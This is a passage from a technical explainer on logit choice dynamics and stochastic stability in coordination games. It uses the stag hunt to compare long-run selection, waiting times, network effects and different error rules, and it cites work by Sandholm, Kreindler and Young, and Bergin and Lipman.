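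N[H(x) + λ(2.5x² − 3x)].

*Simple Formulas for Stationary Distributions and Stochastically Stable States* (Sandholm, 2006) derives this separation into a payoff term and an entropy term for a wide class of two-action games. If players ignored payoffs and chose by tossing a coin, only the entropy term would remain, and the population would spend most of its time near an even split between the two actions.

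The expression in square brackets is λ times V(x), the function that increases along logit dynamics. The stationary distribution therefore peaks at the stable logit equilibria and has a local minimum at the boundary between their basins.

### Why the Hare peak is always higher

To compare the peaks, compare any state with its mirror image, in which the numbers of Stag and Hare players are swapped. C(N, k) is the same for both, so only the payoff term matters, and it gives

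P(k)/P(N − k) = exp(−λ(2k − N)/2).

Any state with a Stag majority is therefore less likely than its mirror image at every positive λ. The mostly-Stag peak is lower than the mostly-Hare peak, because it is lower than its mirror image, which is no higher than the mostly-Hare peak. The argument doesn't require a large population or high precision.

At λ = 2, the bracketed expression is 0.98 higher at the mostly-Hare peak than at the mostly-Stag peak. The difference is multiplied by N, so with 100 players the odds against the Stag peak exceed 10⁴² to one. With ten players, the exact formula gives:

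| Precision λ | Time with a Stag majority | Time with all ten on Stag | Time with all ten on Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 21.2% | 0.45% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.36% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.006% | 0.004% | 97.5% |

As λ goes to infinity with N fixed, the share of time the population spends at all Hare approaches 100%, so all Hare is the only stochastically stable state. If N goes to infinity with λ fixed, the population instead spends nearly all its time near the mostly-Hare logit equilibrium, where 6.4% play Stag at λ = 1. Sandholm also calls this second case "stochastically stable", so the term's meaning depends on which limit an author takes.

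Very small groups behave differently. Two hunters with λ = 1 both play Stag 25% of the time, both play Hare 68%, and make different choices the other 7%. Their average payoff is 3.40, more than they would get by always playing Hare. Auletta and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, expected welfare in two-player coordination games exceeds that of the worst Nash equilibrium. In this stag hunt, this holds whenever λ is above 0.20.

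### When payoffs are not straight lines

In Sandholm's formula for logit choice, the payoff term is λ times the area under the payoff-advantage curve from zero to x. For the stag hunt, the area from zero to one is −0.5, which favours Hare. When payoffs are linear in x, the sign of this area always gives the same result as the coin-toss test for risk dominance.

With nonlinear payoffs, the coin-toss test can fail to identify the stochastically stable state. Suppose one action always gives a payoff of 1 and the other gives 3.5x², where x is the share of players choosing it. At an even split, the second action gives only 0.875, so it fails the coin-toss test. But the area under its payoff advantage is 3.5/3 − 1, or about 0.17. Because this is positive, the stochastically stable state is the one where everyone chooses the second action. A player who deviates alone from that state loses 2.5, compared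 with 1 in the other state, and logit players make errors less often when they would lose more.

Sandholm also asks whether a prediction for vanishing noise holds at realistic noise levels. Entropy favours states near an even split but treats all Stag and all Hare alike. More noise therefore can't switch the selected state from one of these extremes to the other, but it can switch it to a mixed state. In Sandholm's example, the second action's payoff advantage is 81x² − 108x + 203/6, and a large population without noise could settle with either 50.3% or 100% of players choosing that action. The area under the payoff advantage is only 0.04 larger up to 100% than up to 50.3%, whereas the entropy of an even split is 0.69. The population therefore spends nearly all its time near an even split until λ exceeds about 16.7, so the vanishing-noise prediction of 100% would be misleading for less precise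 players.

### Individual actions and the Gibbs distribution

On a network, the state has to list every player's action, not just the number of Stag players, because it matters who is linked to whom. There is a formula for the state's long-run probability if the game is an exact potential game. In such a game, some function Φ of all the actions changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action.

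Take two lists of actions, a and b, that differ only in one player's choice. Under the logit rule, the chance of moving from a to b divided by the chance of moving back is the exponential of λ times that player's payoff difference. In an exact potential game this equals exp(λ[Φ(b) − Φ(a)]). Moves between every such pair therefore balance if

P(a) = exp(λΦ(a)) / Σ exp(λΦ(a′)),

where the sum runs over all possible lists a′. Physicists call this the Gibbs distribution. Engineers and computer scientists call the process log-linear learning, and often use it to maximise Φ, because the distribution concentrates on the largest value of Φ as λ grows.

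This formula has no entropy term because it gives the probability of a single list of actions. In the randomly matched stag hunt, C(N, k) lists have k Stag players, and adding up their probabilities gives the earlier formula.

The result depends on both an exact potential and revision by one player at a time. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) show in *The logit-response dynamics* that logit choice can fail to select the maximum of a potential function when the potential is not exact. They also study how the result depends on who revises when. For example, if two hunters with λ = 1 always revise simultaneously, each still plays Stag 28% of the time, as when they take turns at random. But each now responds to the other's previous action, and in the long run their choices are independent. They choose different actions 41% of the time instead of 7%, and their average payoff falls from 3.40 to 2.55.

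### More precision and more links

*Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) uses the Gibbs distribution to study how precision and network links affect coordination. Each player decides whether to work on a joint task of difficulty θ. A player who works receives 1 − θ for each neighbour who also works and −θ for each neighbour who doesn't, so a working player with K neighbours, m of whom work, receives m − θK in total. A player who doesn't work receives nothing.

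If θ is between 0 and 1, everyone working and nobody working are both strict equilibria. Everyone working is payoff-dominant throughout this range but risk-dominant only if θ is below ½. The stag hunt used as the running example has θ = 0.6, with payoffs five times as large.

A potential for this game is the number of links between two workers, minus θ times the workers' total number of links. We can rewrite it as

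Φ = (½ − θ) × (workers' total links) − ½ × (links between a worker and a non-worker).

In a connected network, the last term lowers Φ unless everyone takes the same action. If θ is below ½, the first term is largest when everyone works, and if θ is above ½, it is largest when nobody works. Φ is therefore highest when everyone takes the risk-dominant action.

The Gibbs formula implies that the logarithm of the probability of full agreement on the risk-dominant action changes with the precision λ at a rate equal to that state's Φ minus the average Φ in the stationary distribution. No state has a higher Φ and some have a lower one, so the rate is positive. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probability of full agreement on this action rises strictly with λ.

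Adding a link has the same effect. A new link adds 1 − 2θ to Φ when both players it connects work, −θ when only one does, and zero when neither does. If θ is below ½, the first amount is the largest, so the state in which everyone works becomes more probable. If θ is above ½, zero is the largest, and the state in which nobody works becomes more probable instead.

### How much precision is enough?

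Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the precision needed for a chosen probability of full agreement. Suppose everyone has K neighbours and θ is below ½. A group of m workers has at most mK/2 links within it, so Φ is at most mK(½ − θ). Replacing Φ by this limit in the denominator of the Gibbs formula gives

Probability that all N work ≥ [1/(1 + exp(−λK(½ − θ)))]^N.

The right-hand side is the probability that N independent logit players would all work if each had neighbours who were evenly split between working and not working. To guarantee 90% agreement among 14 players, each factor must equal the fourteenth root of 0.9, which is 0.9925. The log-odds of 0.9925 are 4.886. With θ = 0.3, the calculation is:

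| | 4 neighbours | 8 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of working when neighbours are evenly split | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Log-odds needed for each player | 4.886 | 4.886 |
| Precision that guarantees 90% agreement | 6.11 | 3.05 |

These values are sufficient but can be far higher than necessary. If all 14 players are linked to one another, the bound is 1.88, but summing the Gibbs probabilities exactly shows that 0.54 is enough.

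Wang and colleagues state that the required precision is inversely proportional to K, but their theorem proves this only for an upper bound on that precision. A lower bound can be found from the 14 states with a single non-worker, in which Φ is 0.7K lower. These states alone would prevent 90% agreement unless λ were at least 1.73 with four neighbours or 0.86 with eight. The claim is at least roughly right, because both bounds halve when the number of neighbours doubles.

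Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of links, an even distribution is best when precision is low. For moderate precision, they show only that even networks maximise a lower bound on the probability of agreement, and they leave exact optimality open.

They also claim the result for large networks at any precision, but they approximate Φ by a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for the rare, highly coordinated states that matter most. If everyone has six neighbours, θ = 0.3 and λ = 1, the approximation would give full agreement a probability above 1. The advice to spread links evenly is therefore well supported at low precision and plausible at higher precision.

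### Do links help, or only larger payoffs?

In this model, a player with eight neighbours has twice as much at stake as a player with four. Since doubling payoffs is equivalent to doubling λ, extra links could help only because each error loses more payoff. Dividing each player's payoff by the number of neighbours removes this effect. The bound then requires a precision of 4.886/0.2, or 24.4, whatever the number of neighbours.

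The exact probabilities show much the same pattern. The table below compares 14 players on a ring, where each has two neighbours, with 14 players who are all linked to one another. Again, θ is 0.3.

| Payoffs over neighbours | Precision λ | All work: ring | All work: everyone linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 0.54 | 0.14% | 90% |
| Averaged | 7 | 87% | 90% |

Nearly all of the large effect in the first row comes from higher stakes, but the extra links still help slightly when payoffs are averaged. On a ring, two adjacent non-workers partly support each other's choice, while in the fully linked network each has 12 other neighbours who work.

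Summing a player's payoffs across partners suits tasks where each partnership produces something of its own, while averaging them suits players who divide a fixed amount of time among their partners. Claiming that a better-connected group can tolerate less precise members therefore requires evidence that connections raise the total stakes.

An earlier model in *Rationality and connectivity in stochastic learning for networked coordination games* (Zhang and Vasconcelos, 2023) shows that the effect can reverse. The benefit of working is the share of neighbours who work, but the cost is Kθ/N, which grows with the number of neighbours K, so additional links make the task harder. Zhang and Vasconcelos prove that links raise the probability of the potential-maximising state, which is nobody working, if K is above N/(2θ). Below that threshold, everyone working maximises the potential, and their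 numerical results suggest that links lower the probability of agreement.

Averaging causes another difficulty when players have different numbers of neighbours. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, show that the Gibbs formula then fails, using the example of three players on a line. In the stag hunt, suppose all three start with Hare, and then the middle player and one end player switch to Stag. If the end player switches first, the switching players' payoffs change by −3 and then −0.5, for a total of −3.5. If the middle player switches first, they change by −3 and then +2, for a total of −1. A potential would have to change by the same total in either order, so none exists.

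With summed payoffs, both orders give −4. With averaged payoffs, the population still has a stationary distribution, but finding it requires solving the balance equations for all states together. Blume and Durlauf note that summing avoids this problem but assumes that people with more neighbours care more about conforming.

### Which agreement becomes more likely?

Wang and colleagues find that more precision always helps, in the sense that it raises the long-run probability that the whole population plays the risk-dominant action. In the stag hunt that action is Hare, so their theorem implies that the hunters all play Hare more often as they become more precise. This is consistent with the stag hunt results above, where more precision could lower both the share playing Stag and the average payoff.

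The calculation for 14 players shows that the result is easy to misread. At θ = 0.7, the precisions that guarantee 90% agreement are again 6.11 with four neighbours and 3.05 with eight, because the bound depends only on the distance between θ and ½. But the players now agree on not working, although everyone would earn more if all worked.

For any θ above ½, the odds that everyone is working rather than nobody are exp(−λ(2θ − 1)L), where L is the number of links. These odds fall as the precision λ rises, and doubling the number of links squares them. With θ = 0.6, λ = 1 and 14 players, the odds are about 1 to 270 when each player has four neighbours and 1 to 73,000 when each has eight.

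When θ is between ½ and ¾, the probability of everyone working still rises at first as λ increases from 0. Unanimity of either kind is very unlikely at λ = 0, and a little precision makes both kinds more common. In the table for ten hunters, for example, unanimous Stag rises from 0.10% to 0.45% of the time before it falls. When θ is above ¾, the probability of everyone working falls from the start.

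The jump at λ = 1.378 does not appear in this long-run measure, which doesn't depend on where the population starts. The new Stag peak starts lower than the existing Hare peak and never rises above it.

The switch at θ = ½ also occurs with some variation among players. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) uses simulations and approximate methods from statistical physics to study a similar threshold game on random networks. Each player has a different threshold, the share of neighbours who must work before that player prefers to work. When thresholds vary little and everyone has four neighbours, the stochastically stable state changes from everyone working to nobody working as the mean threshold passes 0.5.

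When the mean threshold is below 0.5, noise can help a population reach the efficient outcome. Dall'Asta finds that players who always choose the best reply can get stuck in one of very many equilibria in which few people work. When thresholds have a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.1, logit players eventually leave the state with the fewest workers, even in large networks, because a series of small changes raises the potential. At a mean of 0.45, that state is a local peak of the potential. Everyone working is still the stochastically stable state, but to reach it players must first make enough errors to pass through states with lower potential.

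## Estimating how long selection takes

In the very long run, a hundred hunters with λ = 2 spend almost all their time near the state where everyone plays Hare. But if they all start by playing Stag, each hunter revises about 180 million times, on average, before half the group plays Hare. For any realistic group of that size, the starting convention therefore decides the outcome, and the long-run prediction never becomes relevant.

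### The barrier out of Stag

The population can leave the Stag convention only if errors bring it down to the boundary between the basins, which is at 67.2% Stag when λ = 2. Until then, it fluctuates around the mostly-Stag equilibrium at 97.8% and visits states with relative frequencies close to those in the stationary distribution. In that distribution, the log-probability of state x is about N[H(x) + λ(2.5x² − 3x)], up to a constant. The expression in brackets is −0.980 at the mostly-Stag equilibrium and −1.141 at the boundary, so the barrier per player is 0.161. The population is therefore at the boundary less often than at the equilibrium by a factor of roughly exp(0.161N), and the waiting time to leave grows with N at the same exponential rate.

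The number of Stag players changes by at most one at a time, so the expected waiting time can also be calculated exactly. Let u(k) and d(k) be the rates at which this number rises and falls when it is k, and let τ(k) be the expected time to get from k to k − 1. Then

τ(k) = [1 + u(k)·τ(k + 1)] / d(k).

Starting from k = N, where k can rise no further, this gives each τ in turn. Their sum is the expected time to reach an even split. One unit of time is again one revision per player.

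| | 20 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revisions per player before half play Hare | 460 | 180 million |
| exp(0.161N) | 25 | 10 million |
| exp(0.8N), the small-noise approximation | 9 million | 6 × 10³⁴ |

If players revise once a day, a group of 20 hunters takes about 15 months to leave Stag, and a group of 100 takes about 500,000 years. The exact times are about 18 × exp(0.161N) in both columns, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from the barrier. Over 1,000 revisions per player at λ = 2, selection matters only in groups of up to about 25.

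The last row of the table uses a common shortcut. *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, I* (Sandholm and Staudigl, 2014) studies the limit in which noise goes to zero first and population size then goes to infinity. In this limit, only the payoffs players lose by their errors matter. The barrier is then λ times the area under Stag's payoff advantage, 5x − 3, from 60% to 100% Stag. That area is 0.4, so the barrier is 0.8 per player at λ = 2.

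The shortcut leaves out entropy, which makes the more mixed states near the boundary more likely. Between the mostly-Stag equilibrium and the boundary, the payoff term falls by 0.69 per player while entropy rises by 0.53, so the barrier is only 0.16 per player.

| Precision λ | Barrier per player | Small-noise approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.378 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.016 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.80 |
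| 3 | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

At high precision, the approximation's error is a smaller share of the barrier, but its absolute size stays near 0.67, the entropy of a population with 60% playing Stag. For a hundred players, the approximation therefore overstates the waiting time by a factor of about exp(67) even at λ = 5.

At the critical precision, the Stag peak of the stationary distribution merges with the valley beside it, so the barrier vanishes. Below that precision, the population drifts to Hare even without an unlikely run of errors.

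### When selection is fast in a fully mixed population

Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, turned this observation into a general condition. In their model, two players get 1 + α each if both choose an innovation, 1 each if both keep the status quo, and nothing if they choose differently. Everyone starts with the status quo. At each step, one randomly chosen player sees the population's current shares and revises by the logit rule with precision β. Selection is fast if the expected number of revisions per player before a majority adopts the innovation stays below some fixed limit, however large the population.

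The condition depends on the payoff gain α and the precision:

- If β is at most 2, selection is fast for every positive α. At β = 2, a player chooses the innovation by mistake 12% of the time when nobody else has adopted it.
- If β is above 2, selection is fast whenever α exceeds (exp(β − 1) + 4 − e)/β − 2.

At an initial error rate of 5%, for example, β is 2.94 and a payoff gain of 81% is enough.

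Every symmetric two-action coordination game can be rewritten in this form, with the risk-dominant action as the "innovation" even if it pays less. The gain α is the difference between a lone deviator's losses at the two equilibria, divided by the smaller loss, and β is λ times the smaller loss. In the stag hunt, a lone deviator loses 3 at all Hare and 2 at all Stag, so Hare is the innovation, α is 0.5 and β is 2λ. Kreindler and Young's condition then guarantees fast selection for λ up to 1.349, close to the exact threshold of 1.378. These values of λ correspond to error rates of 6.3% and 6.0% at all Stag.

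"Slow" here describes how the waiting time grows with the population, so a slow process can still finish quickly in a small group. At λ = 1.5, just inside the slow range, a group of 100 hunters takes about 130 revisions per hunter to leave Stag, but a group of 1,000 takes about 300 million per hunter.

Kreindler and Young report waiting times of 20 to 50 revisions per player at an initial error rate of about 5%. When α is just on the fast side of its critical value, the population moves slowly through the bottleneck where the response curve nearly touches the diagonal. They prove that the waiting time grows as the inverse square root of the distance between α and that critical value. The stag hunt follows the same pattern in λ. A large population starting at all Stag needs about 9 revisions per player to reach an even split at λ = 1.2, 16 at 1.3 and more than 50 at 1.37.

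Players who see only a few others can switch faster. If each revising player looks at k randomly chosen others, selection is fast at any noise level when α exceeds k − 2, because one adopter in the sample makes the innovation the better reply. The stag hunt meets this condition for samples of two. A hunter who sees one Stag player and one Hare player does better with Hare, so a few initial errors are enough to start a spread of Hare that continues even if later errors are very rare.

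### Footholds in a network

Glenn Ellison had shown in 1993 that selection can be fast even when there is too little noise to remove the inferior equilibrium of the fully mixed game. In his model, players on a ring respond only to nearby players. Suppose the players are hunters who each have two neighbours and care about their average payoff. A hunter with one neighbour playing Stag and the other playing Hare does better with Hare, the risk-dominant action. Two adjacent Hare players therefore both do better by keeping Hare, and the Stag players beside them do better by switching to it. A small cluster of Hare players can form by chance and then grow at both ends.

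At λ = 2, a hunter with two Stag neighbours switches to Hare by mistake in 1.8% of revisions, and a hunter with one Stag and one Hare neighbour chooses Hare in 73%. An approximate calculation from these rates gives about 13 revisions per player for half the ring to switch. This time hardly depends on the number of players, because clusters form and grow in many places at once. In the fully mixed population of a hundred, with the same game and precision, the time was 180 million revisions per player.

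More connections can slow selection down. Kreindler and Young report that Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi found slower selection on networks of mostly local links as the proportion of distant links rose. Diseases, by contrast, spread faster in well-connected networks, because one infected contact can be enough to pass them on. Hare becomes the better reply for a hunter with many Stag neighbours only after several of them switch.

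Network structure matters less when the payoff gain α is large. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, prove that selection is fast on every network in which all players have the same number of neighbours, provided that α exceeds 0.83 and the initial error rate is at least 5%. If α is at least 1.5, the innovation takes fewer than 80 revisions per player on average to spread widely in any network without isolated players. The stag hunt's gain of 0.5 is too small for either result. A hare would have to be worth more than 3.23 for α to exceed 0.83, and at least 3.57 for α to reach 1.5.

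### General results on speed

Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, give a method that covers both fully mixed and local interaction. The method is to find a quantity, such as the share playing the risk-dominant action, that rises on average by at least a fixed amount per unit of time until the population reaches the target set of states. The expected time to reach that set then has an upper bound that does not depend on population size. They also require that the population leave the set slowly, because a brief visit would hardly count as selection.

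The method works for combinations of local and global interaction. In one example, players on a ring respond to their two immediate neighbours and two random members of the population. Two players get 2 each if both choose action A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Players choose the worse response in a fixed share ε of revisions. If ε is above 6.5%, the population quickly reaches states in which the share playing A is more than 1 − 1.5ε, which is 89.5% when ε is 7%.

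Bounded waiting times are harder to obtain for larger classes of games. Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, study how long populations take to come close to any Nash equilibrium and stay close for most of the time. They construct a three-player game with eight strategies in total in which this time grows exponentially with population size if shocks hit players independently. Shocks that affect many players at once can keep the time bounded, for example by temporarily stopping everyone who uses one strategy from switching to another. This time does not measure how long selection between equilibria takes, because a population in which everyone plays Stag is already at a Nash equilibrium.

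A similar caution applies to *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024), which bounds the convergence time of logit revision in general potential games. There, "efficient" means that the equilibrium maximises the potential, and in the stag hunt the equilibrium that does so is all Hare.

### What happens during the wait

If a population takes too long to reach the stationary distribution, we still need to predict its behavior before then. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011), in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, call a probability distribution over states metastable if a population that starts from it stays close to it for a long time. They also measure how long the population takes to get close to such a distribution from a given start. A metastable distribution is useful for prediction when this time is short.

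When two hunters both play Stag at λ = 5, errors are so rare that "both play Stag" is an accurate prediction for hundreds of revisions. Auletta and colleagues had already proved that the time to approach the stationary distribution in this game grows in proportion to exp(2λ). If the hunters instead start with different actions, whoever revises first nearly always matches the other. They soon agree on Stag or Hare with about equal probability, and this even split then lasts. In the metastability paper's proof, a mismatched pair quickly approaches the stationary distribution. This is wrong at high precision, but the theorem still holds if the even split replaces the stationary distribution in that step.

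With many players, the initial majority can determine the convention. Auletta and colleagues study a game without a risk-dominant action in which all N players interact with one another and each player's payoff is summed over partners. If precision is high enough and one action starts with a sufficient majority, the population almost certainly reaches unanimity on that action within N⁴ revisions in total. It then stays there for a time that grows faster than any power of N. With 10,000 players, at the lowest precision the theorem allows, a majority of 5,071 to 4,929 is sufficient.

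On a ring, if one action is risk-dominant and precision is very high, two adjacent players using it are almost always enough for it to take over. If d players use it but none are adjacent, the chance that it fails to take over is at most about 1/(2^d + 1). If neither action is risk-dominant, an action's chance of taking over is almost equal to its initial share, wherever its users are on the ring.

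These ring results also show a limit to Ellison's mechanism. Clusters of Hare spread quickly once they exist, but very precise players hardly ever create the first one. This is why Auletta and colleagues find that unanimity on either action can last a very long time on a ring too. With local interaction, selection time no longer grows exponentially with population size, but it still depends on how precise players are.

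A long-lived state need not be a convention. Auletta and colleagues also study a game in which each player gets 1 if all N players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. When at least two players choose each of the two actions, no single player can change anyone's payoff, so everyone chooses at random. A population in such a mixed state reaches unanimity with a probability below 1 in 2^(N − 1) per revision. For 30 players, that is less than 1 in 500 million, and more precise choices do not make it more likely.

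*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes a similar pattern in history, where norms persist for long periods and then change suddenly. Foot binding, for example, was a norm in China for many centuries but disappeared almost entirely within a generation. This is consistent with metastability, but it doesn't show that accumulated errors caused the change, because a change in payoffs that removed the old equilibrium would also produce a sudden shift.

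### The best precision for a fixed horizon

With higher precision, a population takes longer to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium but follows it more closely once there. The table shows the share still playing Stag in a very large, fully mixed population where everyone starts by playing Stag.

| Precision λ | After 20 revisions per player | After 100 revisions per player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 35% |
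| 1 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 1.25 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 1.3 | 4% | 2.3% |
| 1.37 | 83% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 98% | 98% |

At low precision, the population leaves Stag quickly, but many players keep choosing it by mistake. At λ = 2, players would make almost no errors at the Hare equilibrium, but the population never reaches it. The precision that puts the most players on Hare by a fixed date lies in between, at about 1.25 for a horizon of 20 revisions and close to 1.37 for 100. A longer horizon allows a higher precision because the population has more time to get through the bottleneck.

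In a finite population, the best precision can be above the critical value. A hundred hunters with λ = 1.5 leave Stag after about 130 revisions each and then settle at about 1.2% Stag. Over a horizon of 1,000 revisions each, they do better by this measure than hunters with λ = 1, who settle at 6.4%, or hunters with λ = 2, who almost certainly still play Stag. Extending the horizon further brings only small gains, because the waiting time grows exponentially with N times the barrier per player. Ten times as many revisions allow that barrier to rise by only about 2.3/N.

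This precision is best only if the aim is to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. Faster selection benefits the players if that equilibrium also gives them higher payoffs, as an innovation with a positive α does in Kreindler and Young's game. But in the stag hunt, hunters get higher payoffs while the Stag convention lasts, so they are better off if selection takes longer than they will be playing.

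## Checking whether another kind of error gives another answer

The long-run results so far assume that players err according to the logit rule. In the model of Mailath and colleagues, players instead make every error with the same small probability. Under the probit rule, payoff disturbances are normally distributed, and players avoid large losses even more reliably than under the logit rule. In the stag hunt, all three rules select Hare. They can select different equilibria if payoffs are not linear, the game has two roles, or there are more than two actions.

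### The cost of an error

*Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) compares choice rules by how fast the probability of an error vanishes as precision λ rises. If this probability falls roughly as exp(−λc), then c is the error's decay rate. For an error that lowers the payoff by d, the decay rate is d under logit choice. Under probit choice, it is d²/4 if each disturbance has variance 1/λ. Under uniform mistakes with probability ε = exp(−λ), it is 1 for every error.

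When players err independently, the probabilities of their errors multiply, so under logit choice their payoff losses add up. To leave all Hare, the share playing Stag must rise from 0 to 60%, and a player who errs at share x loses 3 − 5x. The total loss per player is the area under this line, 0.6 × 3/2 = 0.9. To leave all Stag, 40% of the players must switch, and the total loss is the area of 0.4 from the previous section. For uniform mistakes, we only need to count the errors.

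| Error rule | Cost of an error that loses d | Leaving all Hare | Leaving all Stag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Logit | d | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| Probit | d²/4 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 3.4 |

Under every rule, Hare is harder to leave than Stag, so the population spends almost all its time at Hare as noise vanishes. The table's values can be compared only within a row, because λ measures something different in each row. Hare's value is 1.5 times Stag's under uniform mistakes, 1.5² times under logit errors and 1.5³ times under probit errors. Hare's basin is 1.5 times as wide as Stag's, and the largest loss from a mistake there is also 1.5 times as large. The ratio for uniform mistakes reflects only the width, while the logit and probit ratios also reflect the size of the losses.

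Even when the two rules select the same equilibrium, they can take very different amounts of time to reach it. At λ = 2, a logit player facing an all-Stag population errs 1.8% of the time. If uniform players err at that same rate, a group of 20 hunters takes about 190 million revisions per player to leave Stag, compared with about 460 under logit choice. Logit choice is faster because its errors become more common as Stag's advantage shrinks, so each error makes the next one likelier, while the uniform error rate stays the same until that advantage is gone.

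### When the rule doesn't matter

The agreement in the stag hunt follows from its linear payoffs. Hare's payoff exceeds Stag's by more than a in a fraction (3 − a)/5 of all states, and Stag's exceeds Hare's by more than a in a fraction (2 − a)/5. The first fraction is larger for every a from 0 up to 3. Sandholm calls an action with this property stochastically dominant, and proves that an equilibrium of a two-action coordination game is stochastically stable under every noisy best-response rule exactly when its action is stochastically dominant. (If the comparison is tied, the other equilibrium may be stable too.) With linear payoffs, stochastic dominance is the same as risk dominance.

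Sandholm's theorem assumes that how unlikely an error is depends only on how much payoff it loses. *How Noise Matters* (Blume 1994) shows why this assumption matters, using rules in which the log-odds of choosing Stag are λ times some increasing function g of Stag's payoff advantage Δ. Blume calls the noise skew-symmetric if g(−Δ) = −g(Δ), which means that an advantage of a given size helps Stag exactly as much as it would help Hare. Every skew-symmetric rule selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-action games with random matching. For every rule of this form that is not skew-symmetric, Blume constructs a coordination game in which the rule selects the other equilibrium.

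If errors come from payoff disturbances, the result holds when the disturbances to the two actions have the same distribution, or when each distribution is symmetric. Skewed misperceptions of a single action can break it. Suppose hunters judge Hare correctly but badly overestimate Stag with probability ε and badly underestimate it with probability εⁿ. The population leaves Hare if 60% of hunters overestimate Stag, and leaves Stag if 40% underestimate it. With N hunters, these events have probabilities of roughly ε^(0.6N) and ε^(0.4nN), so when ε is small the population ends up at Stag if n is above 1.5.

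With nonlinear payoffs, even skew-symmetric rules can select different equilibria. Suppose one action always pays 1 and the other pays kx², where x is the share of players choosing it. Blume's calculations for this family of games imply that uniform errors select the second action if k is above 4, and logit errors do so if k is above 3. For probit errors, the threshold is about 2.7. In the earlier example with k = 3.5, logit errors therefore select the second action, although it is better at only 47% of states, and uniform errors select the first.

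### Error rates that depend on the state

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, made the best-known objection to selection by rare mistakes. They questioned the assumption that people experiment equally often in every state of the population. People have little reason to try anything else when everyone is at the best outcome in the game, but at the worse equilibrium they might experiment in the hope of reaching the better one.

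In their example, both players get 8 if they choose the first action and 6 if they choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 4. In the mixed equilibrium, 60% play the first action, so the basins are the same as in the stag hunt. Let the error rate be ε in the basin of the second action and εᵃ in the basin of the first. Leaving the first action's basin takes errors by 40% of the population, and leaving the second's takes errors by 60%. In a large population, the first, payoff-dominant equilibrium is therefore selected when 0.4a exceeds 0.6, so any a above 1.5 reverses the usual result.

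Bergin and Lipman's theorem applies much more generally, to any process that has several possible long-run outcomes without errors, such as one for each strict equilibrium. The errors can be added in any way that lets the population eventually move between all states, changes the process continuously, and makes exits from a state depend only on that state's own error rate. Choosing how fast the error rates vanish in different states can then make the population spend almost all its time at any strict equilibrium, or divide its time between several in any proportion.

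The error rates must vanish at different speeds for this to work. If errors at Stag are always a tenth as common as errors at Hare, the limit is still Hare. But a constant ratio can matter a lot before the limit. If a hundred hunters err 1% of the time when Hare is better and 0.1% of the time when Stag is better, they spend roughly equal time near the two conventions. If both rates fall tenfold, the odds become about 10²⁰ to one in favour of Hare. A prediction for vanishing noise can therefore be wrong for a real population even if its assumptions about the limit are right.

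Bergin and Lipman ask for a model of why errors occur, to show which error rates are reasonable. *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2002) offers one. Players can make errors rarer by taking more care, but care takes effort, so they weigh that effort against the payoff they would lose through errors. Errors are then rarer at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which restores the original result. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the result comes from players' attention to payoff losses, not from the effort of taking care.

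Logit choice fits this reply, because its error rate also vanishes faster at all Hare than at all Stag.

Other plausible motives for experimenting favour Stag. For example, suppose a player experiments with probability exp(−λ(π − m)), where π is the player's current payoff and m is the lowest payoff the player considers acceptable. The resistance to leaving Hare is then 0.6 × (3 − m), and the resistance to leaving Stag is 0.4 × (4 − m). With m = 0, these are 1.8 and 1.6, and Hare is selected. With m = 2, they are 0.6 and 0.8, and the population spends most of its time at Stag. Raising m makes players experiment more at both conventions, but it lowers the resistance more at Hare because leaving Hare takes more errors.

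People may also choose the direction of their experiments. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2017), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, study bargaining between players who experiment only with demands that would benefit them if everyone adopted the new terms. Adding this restriction to logit choice makes the long-run division more equal. In the stag hunt, such players would sometimes try Stag when everyone plays Hare but would never try Hare when everyone plays Stag, so the Stag convention would last forever once the population reached it.

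Choosing between these rules requires evidence about behaviour, such as laboratory data on whether people make costly errors less often.

### Two roles with different stakes

In games with two roles, even the three standard rules can give different answers. Suppose buyers and sellers each choose standard A or B, and earn nothing if their choices differ.

| | Both choose A | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|
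| Buyer's payoff | 3 | 7 |
| Seller's payoff | 24 | 6 |

Standard A is risk-dominant, since 3 × 24 exceeds 7 × 6. Buyers prefer A when more than 70% of sellers use it, and sellers prefer A when more than 20% of buyers do. The B convention can end in two simple ways: 20% of buyers switch to A by mistake, losing 7 each, or 70% of sellers do, losing 6 each. To end the A convention, either 80% of buyers must switch to B by mistake, losing 3 each, or 30% of sellers must, losing 24 each.

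Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, solves the problem of finding the cheapest escape for large populations under each rule. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the solutions give these costs, per member of one population:

| Error rule | Leaving A | Leaving B | Selected standard |
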